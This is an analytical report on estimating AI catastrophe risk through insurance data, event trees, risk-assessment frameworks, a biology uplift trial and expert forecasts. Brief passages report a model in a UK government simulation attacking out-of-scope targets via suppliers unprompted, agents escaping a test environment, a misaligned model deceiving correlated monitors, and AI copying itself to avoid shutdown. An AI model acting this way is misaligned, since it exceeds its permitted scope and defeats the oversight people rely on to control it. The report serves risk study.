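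Leung and colleagues admit that they have no data on the frequency or size of AI claims. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, which found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. The policies on sale are therefore poor evidence of where losses occur.

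Trout and colleagues go further and estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst losses grew. Their examples range from Air Canada's invented refund policy to a solar company that says false claims in Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and several of them work for a company that sells AI insurance. The growth in the worst losses is also weaker evidence of worsening severity than it may seem, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. At *a* = 1.1, doubling the number of incidents typically makes the largest loss about 1.9 times as large.

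Still, insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare disasters well with little data. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious nuclear incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this to be the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of once in 20,000 years. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. AI insurers could similarly test their clients' systems, but those systems change much faster than reactors.

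### A worked estimate of the tail

The software precedents allow a rough calculation. On the higher estimate for NotPetya, two software failures cost at least $5 billion each in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. Assume that AI products cause failures of this size a tenth as often, or once in 50 years, and that no failure can cost more than $1 trillion. The result then depends on the exponent:

| Exponent *a* (assumed) | Yearly chance of a failure costing $50 billion or more | Expected yearly loss from all failures of $5 billion or more |
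|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | $200 million |
| 1 | 1 in 500 | $630 million |
| 0.65 | about 1 in 220 | $1.6 billion |

The earlier estimate for ordinary failures was $96 million to $967 million a year, if unrecorded failures are small. Failures nobody has yet observed could therefore add as much as the ordinary ones, or more.

The assumed frequency matters as much as the exponent. If AI products caused these failures as often as other software does, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. The software record is also thin, with only two events in a decade, which is statistically consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 a decade. An analyst should report such a range rather than present the middle row as the answer.

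### Whether small incidents predict large ones

If large failures were just unlucky versions of small ones, an analyst could estimate their frequency from the plentiful records of small incidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People often draw these numbers as a pyramid, and many safety managers concluded that preventing accidents at the base would prevent a proportionate number at the top.

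This is reasonable when an accident's severity depends on luck. A worker who slips on a ladder may get a bruise or a broken neck. Some evidence supports the idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows that a low rate of small accidents doesn't mean a low risk of a large one. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries. Better guards and handrails can lower that rate by preventing falls, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers who relied on the injury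 rate had got a false picture of the danger.

Managers had more relevant warnings. Liquid levels had been abnormally high during most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years, and the same vent system had released flammable vapour several times since 1994. There was a similar contrast before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed 11 people. Company managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss work.

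Small incidents therefore help predict a disaster when they arise from the same causes. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread in May 2017, used the same Windows flaw as NotPetya did a month later. WannaCry caused about $4 billion in losses, yet millions of computers remained unprotected. The unauthorised messages and internet access that OpenAI staff noticed before the Hugging Face intrusion were similar warnings. Counting unrelated errors, such as an airline's misquoted fares, would not have helped predict NotPetya or the intrusion.

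For an AI company, the relevant warnings include faulty model updates that it had to withdraw, agents that gained permissions they should not have had, and an unusually high number of automated decisions overturned on appeal. Public databases contain few of these events, so companies have to keep their own records.

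## Modelling the paths to a model-level catastrophe

Because there are no model-level catastrophes to count, an analyst has to break the path to one into steps and estimate the probability of each. This always produces a number, but its reliability depends on the evidence for each step, and most steps have little evidence.

### How little a clean record rules out

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−λ*T*). By the usual 95% standard, a clean record rules out any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. The highest rate that survives is

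λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

People have used capable chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophe, which rules out only rates above 0.75 catastrophes a year. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, which would be alarming, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in four years. It would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 a year.

The bound is even weaker if the rate is rising. If the rate has doubled every year, most of the risk falls in the latest year, and the same clean record is consistent with a rate of up to 1.6 for that year.

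The record for biological weapons is longer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. As far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the 80 years since 1945, so the bound is 3/80, or about 1 in 27 a year. But nearly all of those years came before capable language models, so the record limits the risk without AI and is very little evidence of how much AI adds.

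### An event tree for a biological attack

An *event tree* starts with an initiating event and branches at each later step, depending on whether the step succeeds. A *fault tree* works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety.

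The tree below shows the steps in an attempt to start a pandemic. All the figures are assumed. In the tree, AI changes only the chance of success at one step, making a working biological agent.

| Step | Assumed figure | Yearly frequency without AI | Yearly frequency with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor: people with enough training to try | 500,000 | | |
| Intent: share who seriously try in a given year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
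| Access: they get a laboratory and materials, and nobody stops them | 10% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Success: they make a working agent | 2% without AI, 4% with it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Release: they release it effectively | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Spread: the release causes a pandemic | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

AI is responsible only for the difference between the last two figures, an extra 1 in 20,000 chance each year. Researchers call this increase *uplift*. If we assume a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the uplift would be 500 expected deaths a year.

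AI might also change other steps, by persuading more people that an attack is feasible or helping them find a supplier who asks no questions. If it also raised the number of attempts by half and the chance of access from 10% to 15%, the yearly frequency would be about 1 in 4,400, and the uplift would be 3.5 times as large as before. Defenders can also use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster. If this halved the chance of spread, it would cancel the doubled chance of success in the original tree.

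People can check the early steps of a tree against experience. This tree implies a serious attempt every two years, which an intelligence agency could compare with its files. The low chance of success has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. The last steps are much harder to check because, without AI, the tree implies only one effective release in 2,000 years.

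The closest published parallel is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which uses historical cases, expert estimates and comparisons with similar events. It starts from a hypothetical test result in which the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza rises by 10 percentage points. It then estimates how much this would raise the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker.

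### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft call this approach *probabilistic risk assessment*. They can usually divide a plant into pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a language model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that relies less on failure data.

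The framework requires assessors to work through a standard list of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each item, assessors imagine the highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace the path forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They must consider harm from incompetence as well as from competence, so the method can cover deployment failures too.

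Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, so they do not have to give an exact probability. They also assign it one of six levels of severity. A workbook converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card, a grid of all the scenarios, and a log of the evidence and assumptions behind them. The evidence can come from tests, past events, theory or judgement. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can use that result as partial evidence for one step of a misuse scenario.

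The log is probably the most useful output, because critics can see which assumption to challenge. The risk levels are less suitable for comparing catastrophes with deployment failures. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest estimate, and the report card gives only the worst scenario in each group. If three assessors put a scenario at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the framework would use 1 in 1,000. This is a reasonable precaution in a safety review, but an analyst who compares that figure with an average loss from deployment failures will overstate the catastrophic risk. The levels also come from a risk matrix, so they have the defects that Cox described.

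Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and that different teams may not reproduce them. When they described the workbook, it was only in its first user tests, so there was little evidence on how much teams' estimates would differ.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, aims to quantify a smaller set of scenarios. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as two connected tasks, setting out the causal path from a hazard to harm and estimating its likelihood and severity. They stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. An AI model that solves 80% of a set of hacking problems is more worrying than one that solves 20%, but neither score gives the number of attacks or the damage they would cause.

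Murray and colleagues turn this into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that could show how much AI helps.
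5. Ask experts how the estimates would change at a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The result is a range of yearly losses, which a regulator could compare with a fixed limit. Aviation already has such a limit in the United States, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

SaferAI has mostly tested the method on cyberattacks, for which there is more data than for pandemics, but much of the input is still judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the estimates for a world without AI come from intelligence on cyber threats, past cases and expert review, with one expert checking each scenario. A panel of experts estimated AI's effect for a single scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers experimented with using language models in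 place of the experts. This is cheap, but a language model may repeat common opinions about AI risk without adding evidence, so its answers need checking against experts' answers.

Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The method would therefore miss the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

The simulation in the sixth step matters because errors in the tree's figures compound. If the figures for intent, access, success and spread were each three times too high, or each three times too low, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel. If the threefold range covers 90% of the possibilities for each figure, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is a factor of nine either way. For the case with AI, that puts the yearly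 chance between about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,100.

The average of that range is about 1 in 4,100, more than twice the central estimate of 1 in 10,000, because a ninefold error upwards adds far more than a ninefold error downwards removes. Expected loss depends on the average, so an analyst who multiplies the central estimates and ignores their uncertainty will underestimate it.

### Steps that depend on one another

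Most current models treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Five quantities form ten pairs that could be related, and ten quantities form 45.

The error can be large. Suppose 10% of attempts come from well-funded groups, which have a 55% chance of getting access and, once they have it, an 11% chance of making a working agent. The other 90% come from amateurs, whose chances are 5% and 1%. Over all attempts, these assumed figures average 10% for access and 2% for success, the same as in the tree without AI. Multiplying the averages gives a 0.2% chance of passing both steps. Calculating the chance for each group before averaging gives 0.65%, more than three times as much, because the groups most likely to get access are also the most likely to succeed once they have it.

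Dependence between failures matters even more for loss of control. If a company has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, a misaligned model would get past all three in 1 case in 1,000. But a model clever enough to deceive one monitor may be able to deceive the others. If whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, the model would get past all three in 1 case in 10.

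A *Bayesian network* can represent such links by letting the probability of each event depend on what has already happened, but it requires more estimates. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 32 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

A diagram of failure paths leaves out any path its maker did not imagine. Engineers already face this problem, but the parts they model, such as valves, do not search for the missing paths. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system might find and exploit new ways to fail, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a second way out of their test environment.

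### The novice biology trial

The best public evidence on the success step comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

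Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder, and nine completions are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

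Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

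Putting the pooled estimate into the event tree would raise the chance of making a working agent from 2% to about 2.6%, and the yearly chance of a pandemic from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 15,000. The range for the yearly chance runs from 1 in 29,000, which would mean AI makes attackers less successful, to 1 in 8,500. The doubling assumed in the tree lies inside this range.

The trial is weaker evidence about the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps, which they practised separately and in simplified form. A real attacker would have to do all of this, but could take longer than eight weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer or more specialised tools may make fewer of these errors. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

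The participants were also novices. In the example with two groups of attackers, amateurs account for only 7% of the cases that pass both steps, so doubling their success would raise the total risk by 7%, compared with 93% for doubling the success of the well-funded groups. Those shares are assumed, but they show that even a trial that measured novice uplift perfectly could miss most of the risk.

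### From test results to real-world risk

In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding is consistent with the trial, which tested older models on people with few skills.

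The judgement is more recent than the trial and covers the group that probably matters more, but it is harder to use in a calculation. "Significantly" could mean a 30% increase or a tenfold one. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of thresholds that refer to "meaningful uplift". A threshold also has only two outcomes, so a model just below it gets the same result as one far below it. The company that makes the judgement also has a commercial interest in it, because it sells the model.

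Test results can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that a failed test doesn't prove a capability is absent, since a better prompt or better tools might reveal it. Language models score higher than experts on some written biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that uncertain biological data and the hands-on nature of laboratory work make it hard to establish what people could do without AI. An error in that baseline affects every estimate of uplift.

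Cybersecurity tests can come closer to real conditions, because a simulated network resembles a real one more than a written question resembles a laboratory. Jackson and colleagues welcome the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in one AISI simulation, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, without being asked to. It completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off.

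This is good evidence that the model can carry out such an attack and sometimes will, but it does not mean that 29.2% of real tasks would end in one. The real frequency also depends on how often people give the model a similar task and how often safeguards stop the attack. If safeguards block 99% of attacks, 1,000 similar tasks a year would lead to about three successful attacks a year, and ten would lead to about one every 34 years. The ratio between the two models, nearly five to one, is a better guide to how the risk is changing, if the safeguards work equally well on both.

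### Correcting for a flawed model

Every estimate so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters for very small probabilities. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A risk report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is right. Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The case where the argument is right adds 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

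A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can contain calculation mistakes, rest on a wrong theory, or apply a sound theory to the wrong model of the situation. For AI, the most likely flaw is probably a missing path or a hidden dependence between steps.

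The correction matters less when the original estimate is larger. With the same 1% chance of a serious flaw and one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one, the tree's figure of 1 in 10,000 rises by only 9%. But a tree made of assumed numbers is much more likely to be wrong than a published physics calculation. If the chance of a serious flaw is 30%, the total becomes about 1 in 2,700.

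A flaw could also mean that the tree overstates the risk. If the true figure in the flawed case were close to zero, the total would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 14,000. A 30% chance of a flaw can lower the estimate by at most 30%, but it could raise it many times over. When the estimate is high, allowing for a flaw can lower it substantially. Someone who derives a 10% chance of catastrophe from an argument with a 30% chance of being flawed should settle on about 7%, if the risk is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed. This applies to much of the AI debate, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes.

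The weak point of the correction is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Analysts can't derive this probability from the argument itself, so they have to guess it, and in the first example the guess accounts for 10 of the 11 parts in a million. Someone who wanted a frightening answer could choose a higher number. Analysts should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected figures, along with the guess used in the correction.

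A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If it also gives one in a million and has a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments fail together in only 1 case in 10,000, and the total falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve for AI because researchers often use the same tests and consult the same few experts. If two event trees share their estimates of intent and uplift, an error in those estimates will make both trees wrong.

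## Using expert estimates of catastrophic risk

An analyst who builds an event tree has to ask experts about most of its steps. Asking them directly for the probability of the catastrophe is quicker, and researchers have done so in surveys and forecasting tournaments. Published estimates for catastrophes by 2030 range from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5, partly because the researchers asked about different events.

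### A survey of 24 risks

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, which supplied the severity scale described earlier, is the most useful here because its experts rated ordinary failures and dangerous models on the same scale. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

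For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

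Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of reaching the top level, "catastrophic" (for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses), was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table compares the risks closest to model-level catastrophe with those closest to deployment failure:

| Risk | Raters | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
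| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 103 | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges follow from the overall results. Only five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none fell below 5%. The four largest reductions were between 8 and 10 percentage points, so a risk in neither group cannot have started much above 18%.

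The experts thought that deployment failures, as well as dangerous models, could cause a catastrophe. "False information" in this survey means errors that an AI system produces inadvertently, which makes it a deployment failure. The experts gave it a 1 in 8 chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and gave dangerous capabilities less than twice that probability. With mitigations, the three risks at the bottom of the table are in the same 5% to 10% band as misalignment.

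The difference between the estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information is probably not due to sampling chance. The 95% intervals, 16.9% to 26.4% and 8.9% to 18.1%, overlap slightly, but two separate panels with the same average opinion would rarely differ by 8.7 points. These intervals account only for chance in which experts answered. If all the experts share a mistaken assumption, the true probability could lie far outside these intervals.

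The estimates with mitigations are harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a licensing system for powerful models and another a voluntary code. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence about what any particular safeguard would achieve. Risks that were rated higher to begin with also had more room to fall.

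Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% don't fit well as either deployment failures or model-level risks. Environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%) would build up from the use of AI across an economy, which is closer to Kasirzadeh's slow collapse. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters.

These probabilities cannot be added together. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a total of 42.5% would count that case twice. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how the risks are related. With 18 risks of 10% each, that chance would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn against inferring it.

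### Severity and concern

Overreliance ranked 20th by average severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance rated its severity, while all 272 could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to familiar risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not capture.

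Experts can also reasonably worry more about a moderate harm that is nearly certain than about a terrible one that is unlikely. Some people already depend on chatbots for company or medical advice. An expert who expects many of them to suffer, but does not expect a million deaths, would rank overreliance low on severity and still choose it as a concern.

The experts did not agree on which risk was most concerning. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Dangerous capabilities, which had the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, got 21.6%, the same as the loss of a shared sense of reality. A politician who claims that experts worry most about a particular risk is therefore describing about a quarter of them at most.

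### What the experts thought they were rating

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) overstates the survey's result when it puts the odds at one in five that AI would either become capable of dangerous weapons work or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The experts' 21.5% estimate could also cover a $100 billion loss with no deaths, or a total surveillance state. The survey does not show how they divided the estimate among these outcomes.

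The comments published with the results suggest that some experts were thinking of harm that accumulates over years rather than a single disaster. One expected biased AI decisions to cost more than $2 billion a year and doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, losses would reach the catastrophic threshold in five years. Another expert, writing about toxic content, thought a catastrophe unlikely unless it coincided with something like widespread institutional collapse.

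A third expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that would not have happened without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients seem healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and may die. A better blood test exists, but the same patients might not be able to afford it. This is the baseline problem again, and experts who resolved it differently were estimating different quantities.

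### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams. There were prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

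The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Saeri and colleagues quote the first row as a range and note that the comparison is difficult because their threshold was far lower. They attribute the 3% chance of extinction to the tournament's forecasters in general, but it is the median for only the AI experts.

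### How much of the gap is disagreement

The survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 61 times the forecast of the tournament's AI experts and 2,150 times that of the superforecasters. Some of this gap comes from the events they were asked about, and the method for heavy-tailed losses gives a rough idea of how much. If deaths followed a Pareto distribution with exponent *a*, an event that kills 800 million people would be 800ᵃ times as rare as one that kills 1 million:

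| Exponent *a* (assumed) | How much rarer the larger event is | Gap left with AI experts | Gap left with superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 times | 2 times | 76 times |
| 0.65 | 77 times | none | 28 times |
| 1 | 800 times | none | 3 times |

If the exponent is 0.65, similar to published estimates for cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, the higher death threshold would explain the whole gap with the AI experts. But nobody has measured the exponent for deaths caused by AI. The calculation also treats the 21.5% as if it covered only deaths. If part of it covers financial or political harm, there is less of a gap to explain.

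Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the tournament figures are medians. If nine experts put a risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is 10.8%. This probably matters in the survey, because its experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level. However, the tournament's forecasts for 2030 covered about eight years and the survey's only five, which should have made the tournament's figures higher.

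In the tournament, the superforecasters and the AI experts answered the same question at the same time, so differing definitions cannot explain their disagreement. Their median estimates differed by a factor of 35 for 2030 but by a factor of less than six for 2100. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe than about whether it ever could.

The institute then tried to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and paid them to study the question and argue with each other for eight weeks. Neither group moved much, and at the end the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

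The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent evaluators concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed and whether people will have time to adapt.

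### Forecasts for a specific danger

Forecasts are easier to use when they concern a narrower event and state their conditions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% a year. They expected the risk to rise to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and to fall back to about 0.4% with checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on models.

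The specialists attributed an extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk to AI, compared with 0.005 points in the earlier event tree. The two events differ, because the specialists' epidemic could start with a laboratory accident and needs far fewer deaths to count. The figures in the tree were also assumed. But an analyst who found a 240-fold difference between a tree and a panel would have to check which steps in the tree the panel would reject. If, for example, the panel expects many more attempts than the tree allows for, intelligence agencies may be able to say which estimate is closer.

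Over five years, 1.5% a year adds up to about 7%, a third of the survey's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The survey's figure covers more kinds of attack but has a higher threshold for deaths.

### Who answers, and about what

The most common objection to expert surveys is that worried people are more likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They recruited through a database of researchers, referrals, a public form and direct approaches. Of the 826 people they invited through the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants also needed either two years' work on AI risk or governance, or at least three substantial research contributions, and people who think the dangers are exaggerated are less likely to spend two years studying them.

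Non-response could have a large effect on the average. If one in five of the people invited answered, with an average of 21.5%, and the rest would have averaged 5%, the average for the whole group would be 8.3%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what the people who did not answer think, but the published intervals do not account for how their views might differ.

Saeri and colleagues reply that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept the drawback that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. One might also hope that any exaggeration would affect all 24 risks equally and leave their order intact.

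That hope depends on the same experts rating every risk, but not every expert did. If people who study dangerous capabilities are more alarmed about AI in general than people who study false information, some of the gap between 21.5% and 12.8% reflects the choice of raters. The data are public, so an analyst could repeat the comparison using only experts who rated both risks. A much smaller gap in that group would mean that the panel's ranking is weak evidence about the risks themselves.

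### The case against using these numbers in policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but no theory of similar strength predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a number based on it is too weak to justify burdensome restrictions on everyone else.

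They also deny that a good forecasting record helps, because the usual scoring methods barely punish people who exaggerate small risks. Forecasters often compete on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. This tenfold exaggeration worsens the expected score by

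(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasters could win tournaments for years and still be wrong about rare events by a factor of ten.

This is a strong criticism of the usual evidence, but skill at forecasting rare events can still be tested. If a forecaster gave each of 500 unrelated events a 1 in 100 chance, about five should happen. If none did, the forecaster was almost certainly exaggerating, since an accurate forecaster would see that result less than 1% of the time. Researchers could test this with unusual weather, bank failures and coups. It would still be unclear whether skill with those events carries over to AI.

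Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. A government that does nothing about a risk, for example, has in effect judged it too small to justify acting. The blogger Scott Alexander has also defended probabilities for one-off events, arguing that they are a convenient way to state how sure someone is, and clearer than "unlikely" or "a real possibility".

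Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible, such as better defences against pandemics. This is sensible when such policies exist, but as a general rule it amounts to setting the probability of catastrophe close to zero. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. It is worth the money if that chance is above 1 in 2,500 a year. Under the rule, governments would reject it whatever the evidence, because the safeguard is useless if the risk is negligible.

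MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert survey, argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The full paper refers to American guidelines for dams. The argument is mistaken because a limit designed for dams does not automatically apply to the survey's estimates. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with others that have failed, whereas the survey's numbers, as Saeri and colleagues write, summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The estimates are a good reason to investigate, but they can't establish by themselves that a legal limit has been crossed.

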